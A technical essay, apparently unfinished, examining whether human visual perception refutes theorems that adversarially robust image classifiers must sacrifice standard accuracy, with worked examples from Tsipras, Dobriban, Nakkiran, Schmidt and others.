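# Does human vision refute the tradeoff between adversarial robustness and accuracy?

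## What the claimed tradeoff is and why human vision is raised against it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. The most accurate classifiers are neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled examples. Someone who can inspect a network can make it mislabel a picture, often with high confidence, by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers have learned to train networks that resist such changes, but these networks usually make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. This is called the tradeoff between adversarial robustness and accuracy. Some theorists have proved that no classifier can avoid it on certain kinds of data. Others answer that people seem to avoid it, since they recognise what is in a photograph and a little noise does not fool them.

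### One picture and its budget

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs with 50,000 training images, each 32 by 32 pixels (Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues, 2019, *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*). Each image has one of ten labels: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. A computer represents each image as 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, with a red, green and blue value for each of its 1,024 pixels.

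Take one test image with the label "horse". An adversarial perturbation is a small change to its numbers, chosen to make a classifier err. The perturbation budget, written ε, fixes what counts as small. Under the most common measure, the ℓ∞ norm, ε is the most that any single pixel value may move, and for CIFAR-10 it is usually 8/255. A value of 120 somewhere on the horse's flank may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. All 3,072 values may move at once, each in its own direction. (The ℓ2 norm, the main alternative, limits the straight-line distance between the two images as a whole.)

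Standard accuracy is the share of ordinary, unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every change within the budget. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, write both as simple counts over n test images xᵢ with labels yᵢ. With the ℓ∞ budget in place of their ℓ2 one, the formulas for a classifier f are

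$$\text{standard}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

$$\text{robust}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for all } \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\big]$$

If even one allowed change fools the classifier, the horse counts as an error in robust accuracy. Leaving the image alone is an allowed change, so a classifier's robust accuracy can't exceed its standard accuracy. The gap between one network's two scores is separate from the tradeoff, which is that classifiers with high robust accuracy do worse on ordinary images than classifiers that ignore robustness.

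Nobody can check every allowed change to the horse. Prach and Lampert note that computing a network's robust accuracy exactly is in general NP-hard, which makes it infeasible for large networks, so researchers run attacks instead. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, starts from a random change inside the budget. It calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, moves every value a small step in that direction, pulls back any value more than 8/255 from the original, and repeats. AutoAttack, the standard test, is a fixed set of four attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) lists them as two variants of projected gradient descent, a targeted attack named FAB, and the Square attack, which needs only the network's outputs. A score under AutoAttack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a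 stronger attack could lower it. On RobustBench, the public leaderboard built around this test, one network's score fell from 75.28% to 73.10% after evaluators adapted the gradient attacks to its design.

Adversarial training uses the same attacks while the network learns. At each step, the training program alters its images to fool the current network, then adjusts the network to label the altered images correctly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) describe a ten-step attack as common practice on CIFAR-10 and say that training with it takes about nine times as much computation per step as ordinary training. Adversarial training greatly improves robustness. At 8/255, RobustBench lists 94.78% standard accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy for a network with ordinary training, and 93.68% and 73.71% for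 the leading adversarially trained network.

The one-point loss understates how much accuracy robust training sacrifices, because the leading robust network is much larger and learned from an extra 300 million synthetic images. The best ordinary classifier in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reaches 99.50% accuracy.

The Bayes-optimal classifier gives every image its most probable label, and no classifier has higher standard accuracy. Nobody can build it for photographs, because that would take knowing how often each possible image carries each label. Even this classifier errs on ambiguous images, such as a brown blur that is a horse six times in ten and a deer the other four. It also labels each image without regard to its neighbours. If a likely horse and a likely deer lie within 8/255 of each other, its answer changes between them, and an attacker can exploit the change. The classifier with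 the highest standard accuracy may therefore be fragile.

### Claims of different strength

Three claims go under the name "tradeoff", and they are easy to run together.

1. **Today's methods lose accuracy.** Itazuri and colleagues trained the same network design twice on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 labels, and got 75.84% standard accuracy with ordinary training and 71.52% with adversarial training. Bunzel, comparing 186 robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or similar design, found average losses between 3.5 and 17.5 points, depending on the dataset and budget. This is a record of what people have built so far, and a better method could end it.
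2. **Learners under some limit must lose accuracy.** A classifier that is both accurate and robust may exist, but a learner with so many images, so much computing time or such a family of models cannot find it or cannot express it.
3. **No classifier at all avoids the loss**, for a given distribution and a given budget. More data or computing power would not help.

The loss in claim 3 is a *loss set by the task*, meaning a loss of accuracy that no classifier can avoid because of how the images and labels are distributed. A *loss set by the learner* comes from limited data, computation, model class or training method. The accuracy shortfall recorded in trained networks could come from either or both, and the record alone is not enough to tell which.

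Theorists have studied whether the tradeoff comes from the task or from the learner. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which every highly accurate classifier has low robust accuracy. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) reports a tradeoff that remains even with unlimited training tasks and unlimited examples of each, which also suggests that the task is the source. Other work considers limits on the learner. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) distinguishes the possibilities that robust learning needs more data, more computation, or a more complex classifier than ordinary learning. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) contains tasks for which a robust classifier exists but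 no efficient one does. By contrast, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, show that with a rich enough model class, the loss from requiring robustness stays within a bound that shrinks with ε.

### The argument from human vision

Prach and Lampert argue that an accurate and robust classifier must be possible for many vision tasks, because human perception is one. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) likewise object in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* that the tradeoff results conflict with the standard view of people as robust classifiers with a low error rate.

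- *Accuracy premise.* On a given task, people label ordinary images about as accurately as any classifier can.
- *Robustness premise.* On the same task, people go on giving the right label under every change within the budget ε.
- *Conclusion.* Some classifier, namely the one that people carry in their heads, is both accurate and robust on that task at that budget. So the task does not impose the cost.

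The argument is valid, so its conclusion is true if both premises are. One example is enough, because a claim that no classifier can do something is false if even one classifier does it.

People usually leave out the qualification "about as accurately as any classifier can" when they state the argument, and the argument fails without it. The claimed tradeoff is that the last few points of accuracy are incompatible with robustness, not that robust classifiers must be bad. Suppose the best possible classifier on some task scored 99% and people scored 94% while resisting every attack. People would be both robust and accurate in the everyday sense, but that would not refute the tradeoff, because they would still fall short of the best possible accuracy. The task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed allows a classifier that scores 95% with or without an attacker.

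Both premises must also concern the same task and the same set of changes. People's ability to recognise horses in full-size photographs despite bad lighting is not evidence about 32-pixel images with changes of size 8/255. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) shows that every classification problem has a limit on robustness that no classifier can exceed, and that this limit depends on the data, the strength of the adversary and the measure of distance. Even if human vision were both accurate and robust on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it might not be at 16/255 or on X-rays. Such a result also could not refute a theorem about constructed data, which holds for that data however well people do on photographs. It would show that photographs differ from the constructed data in a way that matters to the tradeoff.

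Even if both premises of the argument from human vision hold, they don't rule out a tradeoff that comes from the difficulty of learning. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four mutually exclusive explanations for the fragility of known classifiers: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They cite human vision as evidence against only the first, and write that humans "seem" robust and have a low but nonzero error rate. Prach and Lampert, who are much more confident about human vision, prove that a robust classifier can exist without being learnable from the available data. For any number of training examples, they construct a family of tasks where a perfectly robust classifier exists and a simple linear rule is always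 right on unaltered inputs, yet every learning algorithm averages below 51% robust accuracy, barely better than a coin flip.

The brain is a finite machine, so if both premises hold, finite hardware can run an accurate and robust rule for classifying photographs. This counts against the view that such a rule is too complex to compute. But it doesn't show how many labelled images a network needs to learn one, and a person has had years of visual experience before seeing a CIFAR-10 horse.

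### The reply from Tsipras and colleagues

Tsipras and colleagues anticipated this objection. They remark that their result seems to go against a common assumption in the field, that classifiers both accurate and robust exist for standard datasets, and they give humans as the example. They then make two replies.

One argument from Tsipras and colleagues challenges the accuracy premise. People score below networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks rely on "brittle features" to which people are naturally invariant. A brittle or *non-robust feature* is a pattern that predicts the label on ordinary images but that a change within the budget can reverse. In the horse picture, it might be a faint regularity of texture, spread over hundreds of pixels and too weak for anyone to see. Real images do contain such patterns. Prach and Lampert found directions in the CIFAR-10 data that contain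 only a tiny amount of its variation and still suffice for good standard accuracy. If networks owe their lead to such patterns, ignoring them makes people more robust but less accurate, as the tradeoff predicts. Tsipras and colleagues cite earlier comparisons for the lower human scores, but say only that brittle features are "potentially" the reason.

In their other reply, they grant the argument but write that even if a perfect and robust classifier exists for some benchmark, the best current networks may still depend on non-robust features, and robust training would reduce accuracy by removing those features. This claim is plausible, but it differs from the one their theorem supports. It attributes the loss of accuracy to the learner rather than the task, so human vision is no objection to it.

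### What would count as evidence for each premise

The obvious way to test the accuracy premise is to have people and networks label the same images and compare their error rates. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, note that networks have matched or passed people on benchmarks such as ImageNet. A network's lead does not by itself support the tradeoff, though. ImageNet includes dozens of dog breeds, and a person who cannot tell two terriers apart may never have learned the difference, which a robust classifier could learn. The lead supports the tradeoff only where it comes from non-robust features, so the scores need to be combined with evidence about which patterns the networks use.

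People also supply the labels, which complicates the comparison between human and model accuracy. Suggala and colleagues therefore treat the human viewer as the Bayes-optimal classifier, which makes the premise that human vision is accurate true almost by definition. This is reasonable for people's collective judgment, but much less so for one person classifying a 32-pixel-wide image.

The robustness premise is harder to test. Robust accuracy is measured under the worst change within the budget, and attacks find bad changes for a network by computing with its internals. No one can do this with a person. Experimenters therefore show people images built to fool some network, so a person who passes has only withstood an attack designed for a network. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, a 2023 paper, states that, strictly speaking, it is unknown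 whether adversarial examples for humans exist. The paper conjectures that their existence is exceedingly unlikely.

An attack can also change what an image shows. The horse in this section comes from a real case, in which Bartoldson and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 test image labeled "horse" and people who saw the result no longer agreed that it was one. An *invalid adversarial image* is a perturbed image that no longer shows its original class to a human viewer. The usual formula keeps the original label, so it marks people wrong when they report what the image now shows. For this reason, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate human accuracy on images attacked this way at around 90%. Suggala and colleagues would not count these changes as adversarial, so whether people pass the test depends partly on how an adversarial change is defined.

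Some experiments on people and robust networks bear on neither premise. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network predicted individual choices about as well as chance (48.6% to 51.3%), whereas the majority choice of the other participants predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. This is good evidence that robust networks do not classify images as people do. But the images were not small alterations of photographs with known labels, so we can learn little from the result about human accuracy or robustness in the sense the argument uses.

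Finally, one can try to reach the conclusion without appealing to human vision. A set of images has *r-separation* if any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart. Everything less than r away from an image can then be given that image's label without conflict, so there exists an accurate classifier that withstands every change smaller than r.

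## Theorems in which no classifier is both accurate and robust

A theorem that rules out every accurate and robust classifier must use data that are not r-separated at the attacker's budget. Theorists have constructed such data in several ways, and the differences matter because photographs might resemble one construction and not another.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues work with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, which occur equally often. An input is a list of d + 1 numbers, called features. The first feature equals the label with probability p and the opposite label otherwise. Each of the other d features is an independent draw from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η is a small positive number:

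$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

When d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean in the direction of zero. A classifier that outputs the sign of the average is right on about 99.87% of ordinary inputs.

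An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.06 can lower every weak feature by 0.06 when the label is +1 and raise every one by 0.06 when it is −1. Each feature varies by about 1 from input to input, so each change is slight. But the changes to an input all have the same sign, so the average now centres on −0.03y, and the averaging classifier is right on about 0.13% of attacked inputs.

The first feature is much harder to attack. A change of 0.06 can at worst move it from 1 to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign. With p = 0.95, a classifier that uses only this sign is 95% accurate with or without the attacker. The Bayes-optimal classifier uses both kinds of evidence and is about 99.95% accurate on ordinary inputs, but the same attack reduces its accuracy to about 0.6%.

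One might hope for some cleverer rule with 99% on both counts. Tsipras and colleagues proved that there is none. If a classifier has standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ, and the budget is at least 2η, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For p = 0.95, the factor p/(1−p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the bound is 95%, and it is tight because the classifier that uses only the first feature attains it.

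### Why the bound holds for every classifier

The proof considers an attacker who only subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature. For an input with label +1, this shifts the mean of those normally distributed features from η to −η, giving them the same distribution as the weak features of a −1 input. An attacked +1 input whose first feature is right therefore has the same distribution as an ordinary −1 input whose first feature is wrong, so no classifier, however complex, can tell the two apart.

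Call an input *agreeing* if its first feature and its weak features come from the same label, and *disagreeing* if they come from opposite labels. Let A be the classifier's error rate on ordinary agreeing inputs and B its error rate on ordinary disagreeing inputs. Ordinary inputs agree with probability p, which gives

$$\text{standard error}=pA+(1-p)B$$

The attack exchanges the two groups. Most attacked inputs disagree, because the first feature is still right and the weak ones now point the other way. The correct answer is also the opposite of what it would be for an ordinary input with the same features, so the classifier is right under attack just where it would otherwise be wrong:

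$$\text{robust accuracy}\le pB+(1-p)A$$

Since p is at least one half, the right-hand side is at most p/(1−p) times the standard error, which is the theorem. For example, suppose a classifier has 99% standard accuracy and p = 0.95. Disagreeing inputs make up 5% of ordinary data, so even if all the classifier's errors fall on them, it gets only one in five of them wrong. Under attack, 95% of inputs disagree, and it gets one in five of those right, so its accuracy under attack is at most 19%.

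The argument applies to any classifier, because the proof in the paper begins with an arbitrary function from inputs to labels. Some later descriptions omit this generality. Morris and colleagues, for example, describe the result as a conflict "over all linear classifiers". That description fits a different theorem in the same paper, about soft-margin support vector machines, which are a kind of linear classifier. For η of at least 4/√d and p of at most 0.975, ordinary training of such a machine gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives an accuracy of p on both measures. Zhao's (2026) monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence*, restates the tradeoff for every robust classifier. The scope matters for the argument from human vision because a tradeoff limited to linear classifiers would not apply to a brain,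 which is nothing like one.

The bound that Morris and colleagues prove for flexible classifiers doesn't contradict the theorem. It assumes that each class has a continuous probability density, but the first feature in this construction takes only two values. It also limits the distance between the best robust decision boundary and the Bayes-optimal one only up to a constant that can grow in proportion to the number of dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions and a fixed budget, that may allow a very large shift.

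### When the conflict disappears

If p = 1, the first feature is always right, and the classifier that uses only this feature scores 100% both on ordinary inputs and under any attack with a budget below 1. The bound no longer restricts anything, since p/(1−p) grows without limit as p approaches 1. The average of the weak features is still 99.87% accurate and still easy to reverse. A learner might use that average and be fragile, but it would not need to do so to be accurate.

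At p = 0.999 the factor in the theorem is 999, so a classifier with 99.95% standard accuracy has at most about 50% robust accuracy. But the first feature alone gives 99.9% standard and robust accuracy, so requiring robustness lowers standard accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. In general, the loss of standard accuracy on this task is at most 1 − p. This mechanism can explain a loss of several points only if the robust feature is wrong on several images in a hundred.

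The conflict also depends on the attacker's budget. The averaging classifier keeps about 84% robust accuracy with a budget of 0.02 and about 98% with 0.01. At 0.01 it has higher standard and robust accuracy than the first feature, so most of the conflict disappears. The theorem needs a budget of 2η because only then can the attacker shift the weak features' distribution all the way to that of the other class.

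### Stripes as wide as the budget

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}(f)=\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}(f)+\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

Natural error is the share of ordinary inputs the classifier gets wrong, or one minus standard accuracy. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across. Every input that fails the robust test counts toward exactly one of the two. For the leading robust network on RobustBench, natural error is 6.32% and boundary error is at least 19.97%.

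The equation holds for any classifier on any data, and it doesn't imply a tradeoff, since both terms could be zero. Zhang and colleagues use it to derive TRADES, a training method with an adjustable balance between the two terms. They show the tradeoff with a separate example, in which inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. The interval is divided into stripes of width ε, with labels alternating between −1 and +1. With ε = 0.1 there are ten stripes, and the point 0.34 lies in the positive stripe from 0.3 to 0.4.

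| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal (follows the stripes) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant (always answers +1) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The Bayes-optimal classifier never errs on an ordinary input, but every point lies within 0.1 of a stripe with the other label, so an attacker can always make it err. The constant classifier is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. No classifier can have lower robust error, because each point in a negative stripe can be paired with the point 0.1 to its right, which is in a positive stripe. The attacker can move either point onto the other, so a classifier can be robustly right about at most one of the two.

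This result depends on a budget as large as the gap between classes. If the stripes stay 0.1 wide but the budget is cut to 0.01, the conflict disappears. The classifier that follows the stripes still has no natural error, and its robust error is 18%, because the interval contains nine boundaries with 0.01 of vulnerable points on each side. No other classifier has a lower robust error. Points with opposite labels that are both robustly right must be more than 0.02 apart, so each change of label adds at least 0.02 to the robust error. Ignoring an inner stripe would avoid two changes of label, removing 0.04 of error, but would misclassify the whole stripe, adding 0.1. Perfect robustness is impossible here, but achieving the best available robustness requires no loss of standard accuracy. Showing only that attacks will sometimes succeed therefore does not establish the tradeoff.

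The stripe attack also changes the input's true label, since a point moved from 0.34 to 0.29 has the label −1. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, 2026) calls such changes "relevant" perturbations and those that preserve the true class "irrelevant". The usual robust accuracy compares the classifier's answer with the original label in both cases. What Liu calls error-region accuracy is based on the label of the altered input, and by that standard the Bayes-optimal classifier would score 100% under every attack. In the terms used for photographs, every successful attack on this classifier produces an invalid adversarial image.

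### Overlapping Gaussian classes

In both constructions so far the data look contrived. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, study something much more ordinary, two classes that each form a Gaussian cloud. The clouds have the same round shape, with variance 1 in every direction, and their centres are at +μ and −μ. The share of inputs with label +1 is π, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget ε smaller than the length of μ. The optimal robust classifier is

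$$\hat y^*(x)=\operatorname{sign}\!\Big(x^\top\mu\,\big(1-\varepsilon/\|\mu\|_2\big)-\tfrac{q}{2}\Big),\qquad q=\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

With ε = 0 this is the Bayes-optimal classifier. It scores each input by how far it lies in the direction of μ and compares the score with a threshold. The best attack pushes the input straight towards the threshold, which has the same effect as moving each of the two centres towards the other by ε.

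If the classes are equally common, q is 0 and the rule does not depend on the budget, so the same classifier is best on ordinary inputs and under attack. With centres one unit from the origin and a budget of 0.5, its standard accuracy is about 84% and its robust accuracy about 69%.

Unequal classes produce a conflict. Dobriban and colleagues illustrate it with centres at the same distance, the same budget, and +1 as the label of only 20% of inputs. Moving the centres closer together makes the score less informative, so the classifier should lean harder on the fact that −1 is more common. The best threshold for the score rises from 0.69 to 1.39. Their formulas give these accuracies:

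| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best on ordinary inputs (threshold 0.69) | 88.8% | 79.2% |
| Best under attack (threshold 1.39) | 86.3% | 81.4% |
| Always answers −1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |

More flexible classifiers would not help. An attacker can move any input within ε of the region where a classifier errs into that region, which in effect enlarges it. Under a Gaussian distribution, among regions of equal probability, those on one side of a flat boundary grow least when extended by ε. Dobriban and colleagues use this fact to show that for any classifier there is a linear one that does at least as well on both ordinary and attacked inputs. They conclude that the tradeoff persists whatever the training method, amount of data or computing power.

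With three classes, accuracy and robustness can conflict even when the classes are equally common. Suppose three such classes lie on a line, centred at −1, 0 and 1 with variance 1, and an attacker can shift each input by up to 0.4. The best classifier on ordinary inputs cuts the line at −0.5 and 0.5, and scores 58.9% on ordinary inputs and 38.6% under attack. A classifier that never predicts the middle class and cuts the line at 0 scores 56.1% and 48.4%. Dropping the middle class therefore lowers standard accuracy by less than three points and raises robust accuracy by almost ten. This happens because the middle class's region is only 1 unit wide, and the attacker can reach 0.4 into it from each side. Dobriban and colleagues observe that the region for a class should either be empty or extend at least the attack budget ε from the class's centre, so the best robust classifier can drop a class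 abruptly after a tiny change in the class shares.

These conflicts arise because the classes overlap, so the same input can carry either label, and because one class is favoured as the evidence weakens, for example by its frequency or its position at the end of the line. Dobriban and colleagues point out that Gaussian classes are not r-separated, and that cutting off their tails to separate them would leave a large test error.

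For an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε, Dobriban and colleagues find that the best robust linear classifier shrinks each feature's mean towards zero by ε and ignores any feature whose mean is smaller than ε. In the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, the weak features have mean 0.03 and the attacker's budget is 0.06, so such a classifier would ignore all 10,000 of them.

### What photographs would have to be like

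For photographs, the natural counterpart of p is the highest accuracy a classifier could reach using only patterns that no change within the budget can reverse. For the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues to apply to CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this accuracy would have to be below 100%. Some photographs of horses, for example, would have to look like deer in every respect that survives the attack, such as outline, posture and large areas of colour, while fainter patterns still revealed the correct label. Tsipras and colleagues found something similar in a simple case, handwritten 5s and 7s, where a linear classifier became more accurate and less robust as they let it use more weakly informative pixels.

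Suppose the label of a picture is whatever people say it shows, and people use only patterns that survive every perturbation within the budget. Then those patterns determine the label, p is 1 by definition, and accuracy and robustness do not conflict. The theorem is more likely to apply when the label comes from something other than the picture, as when the photographer knew that the animal was a deer, or a tissue sample settled what a scan showed.

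The theorem also requires that the attacker can imitate the other class. In the construction, a shift of 0.06 gives the weak features of one class exactly the same distribution as the other's, because the features are independent normal draws that differ only in their mean. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph depend on each other in complicated ways, and an altered photograph may contain patterns that no natural photograph has. A classifier that recognised altered photographs could rely on the robust patterns alone for those, and so reach 99% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, which the theorem rules out when the imitation is perfect.

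The stripe example would need many photographs of different things within about 8/255 of each other. The Gaussian results would need many pictures that could be either of two things, like the brown blur that is a horse six times in ten. Both kinds probably exist, but in numbers too small to reduce accuracy much. Suppose that removing 1% of the photographs that could occur leaves classes more than twice the budget apart. Then some classifier is right about the remaining 99% under every allowed change, so the task itself forces a loss of at most one percentage point of accuracy. The same reasoning limits the loss to 1 − p in the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, where removing the inputs with a wrong first feature leaves two classes that are 2 apart.

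The separation has to hold for every photograph that could occur, and a dataset can't show that directly. With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and a budget of 0.06, two inputs with opposite labels almost always differ by more than 5 in at least one weak feature. A sample as large as CIFAR-10 would contain no close pair with opposite labels, and one could draw a boundary that labels every sampled input correctly by a wide margin. The theorem still applies to new inputs, so no such boundary would be both accurate and robust on them. Measured distances between the classes of a real image collection are therefore weaker evidence against this theorem than against the stripe example.

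Some theorems limit robustness through geometry alone. Zhao gives an informal version for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. If a classifier errs on any appreciable share of the sphere, most points lie close to an error, because a region of moderate size needs to grow only slightly to cover nearly the whole sphere. The typical distance to an error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the dimension. This limit would apply to people too if photographs were spread out in the same way. Accuracy and robustness do not conflict in this setting, however. Tsipras and colleagues note that in a two-class version, a simple classifier reaches perfect standard accuracy, and perfect standard accuracy implies perfect robustness. Zhao also warns against taking the sphere result as proof that robustness on real images is impossible, since images are not spread evenly and may lie near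 a much smaller structured set.

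## Theorems in which the cost comes from the learner or the definition

Other theorems concern tasks where an accurate and robust classifier exists, but the learner cannot find it. The way researchers define robust accuracy can also create a conflict between robustness and accuracy.

### Classifiers that are too simple

In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Preetum Nakkiran assumes that robust image classifiers exist, because humans appear to be robust, and asks whether current models are too simple to match them. His first example resembles the task of Tsipras and colleagues. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is a list of n numbers. Each number equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. The attacker may change each number by up to 0.5.

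Suppose n is 22,500. The sum of the numbers then averages 450 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 150, so its sign is right on 99.87% of ordinary inputs. Random noise of up to 0.5 on every number lowers this only to about 99.8%. An attacker who moves every number by 0.5 against the label shifts the sum by 11,250 and makes the classifier wrong every time. Nakkiran proves that other linear classifiers, which add up the numbers with different weights, can't exceed about 89% robust accuracy at this budget, whatever the value of n. They also face a tradeoff, because using more of the numbers makes them more accurate on ordinary inputs but easier to attack. Using one number gives 51% accuracy with or without an attack, while using three gives 51.5% on ordinary inputs and 13.3% under attack.

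A classifier that first rounds every number to +1 or −1 avoids this problem, because a shift of 0.5 never changes a number's sign. Rounding restores the original values, so the classifier is right on 99.87% of inputs with or without the attack. Rounding doesn't help on the task of Tsipras and colleagues, because their weak features vary continuously and leave no gap between the values of the two classes.

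In Nakkiran's second example, robustness requires far more computation than rounding. An input consists of a string of bits and one extra number, and the label is a function g of the bits. The extra number is 0 or ε, depending on the label, so a classifier that reads only this number is perfectly accurate on ordinary inputs. An attacker with budget ε can erase the difference between the two values, and then the classifier has to compute g from the bits. Nakkiran chooses a g so irregular that any program that does noticeably better than guessing needs time exponential in the number of bits. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but it is exponentially more complex than the one that reads the extra number. He acknowledges that such a function is unlikely in nature, and suggests that a function that is hard only for neural networks of limited size is a more realistic case.

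The evidence on whether real networks are too simple is mixed. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that robustness to four gradient-based attacks tended to improve as networks became more complex, but that simpler functions could do better against Pixle, an attack that uses only a network's output scores. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that neural networks can perfectly fit adversarially altered training images, and even images with random labels. Prach and Lampert found that networks designed for robustness can also fit their training images robustly. These results make a lack of flexibility a less likely cause but don't rule it out, because a rule that works on 50,000 images can be much simpler than one that works on every photograph. The networks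 fail on new images, which suggests a shortage of data.

### Too few examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two Gaussian classes centred at +θ and −θ, where the learner must estimate θ from examples. Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions, each entry of θ is +1 or −1, and the noise in each dimension has a standard deviation of 5. The learner sees one example of class +1 and uses its 10,000 numbers as weights. To classify a new input, it multiplies each number by the matching weight, adds up the products and answers with the sign of the total. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels over 10,000 dimensions, and the learner is right more than 99.9% of the time.

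If an attacker can move every number by 0.25, the noise no longer cancels, because the attacker can push each number against its weight. The weights have an average size of about 4, so the attack takes about 10,200 off a score that averages 10,000, and accuracy falls to about 47%. A classifier that used θ as its weights would lose only 2,500 and would almost never err. An accurate and robust classifier therefore exists, and the learner misses it only because it has too few examples. If the learner averages four examples instead of using one, its accuracy under attack is about 99.96%.

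The gap widens with the number of dimensions d. Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow in proportion to the fourth root of d, so that one example remains enough for 99% standard accuracy. They proved that, at a fixed budget, robust learning needs a number of examples that grows roughly as √d, and that with fewer examples every learning algorithm has a robust error close to one half. The attacker can make the classes indistinguishable to the learner by subtracting the learner's best estimate of θ from inputs of class +1 and adding it to inputs of class −1. When data are scarce, that estimate is so close to zero in every dimension that these changes fit within the budget.

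A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so √d is about 55. The leading robust network used 300 million synthetic images in addition to its 50,000 real ones, a far larger increase than 55-fold, so this theorem alone can't explain why robust accuracy remains low. The number of extra examples needed also depends heavily on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second task, similar to Nakkiran's first example, where linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that rounds its input needs only one. They then added a rounding step to networks trained on MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, and the networks became robust with far fewer images. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

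Robust accuracy requires far more data than ordinary accuracy in Prach and Lampert's construction, where every learner averages below 51% robust accuracy. The construction is like Nakkiran's second example, except that the function that gives the label is unknown to the learner instead of slow to compute. For 50,000 training examples, their recipe gives inputs of 23 numbers. The first 22 are each +1 or −1, and each of the 4,194,304 possible patterns has its own randomly chosen label. The last number is tiny and has the same sign as the label, so a learner that uses it is always right on ordinary inputs. If an attacker sets that number to zero, the learner has to know the pattern's label. It has seen at most 1.2% of the patterns and can only guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy is at most 50.6% on average.

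Prach and Lampert also proved that if some classifier withstands ℓ∞ changes of size δ, then giving each new input the label of its nearest training example achieves at least 99% robust accuracy against changes half that size, provided the learner has 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ examples. For CIFAR-10 and δ = 8/255, that number has more than 4,600 digits. It doesn't predict how many images a good learner would need, because photographs are much more regular than random patterns.

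Learning a robust classifier can take more data than learning an accurate one, even when the classes are separated. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021) studied tasks where some linear classifier has perfect standard and robust accuracy. A learner that places its boundary as far as possible from the training examples has a standard error of order 1/n after n examples. They proved that for every learner, there is some task on which its robust error is at least of order d/n, where d is the number of input dimensions. When the classes are barely far enough apart for the perturbation budget, the learner must place its boundary very precisely, and only the examples nearest the boundary show where it belongs.

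Their result changes when the classes are further apart than the budget requires. If the extra distance is γ and the diameter of the data is Δ, a suitable learner has a robust error of order Δ²/(γ²n), which doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that robustness and accuracy are compatible because the classes in image datasets are separated. At least for linear classifiers, that argument also depends on the size of the extra distance.

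### How correct extra examples can make a learner worse

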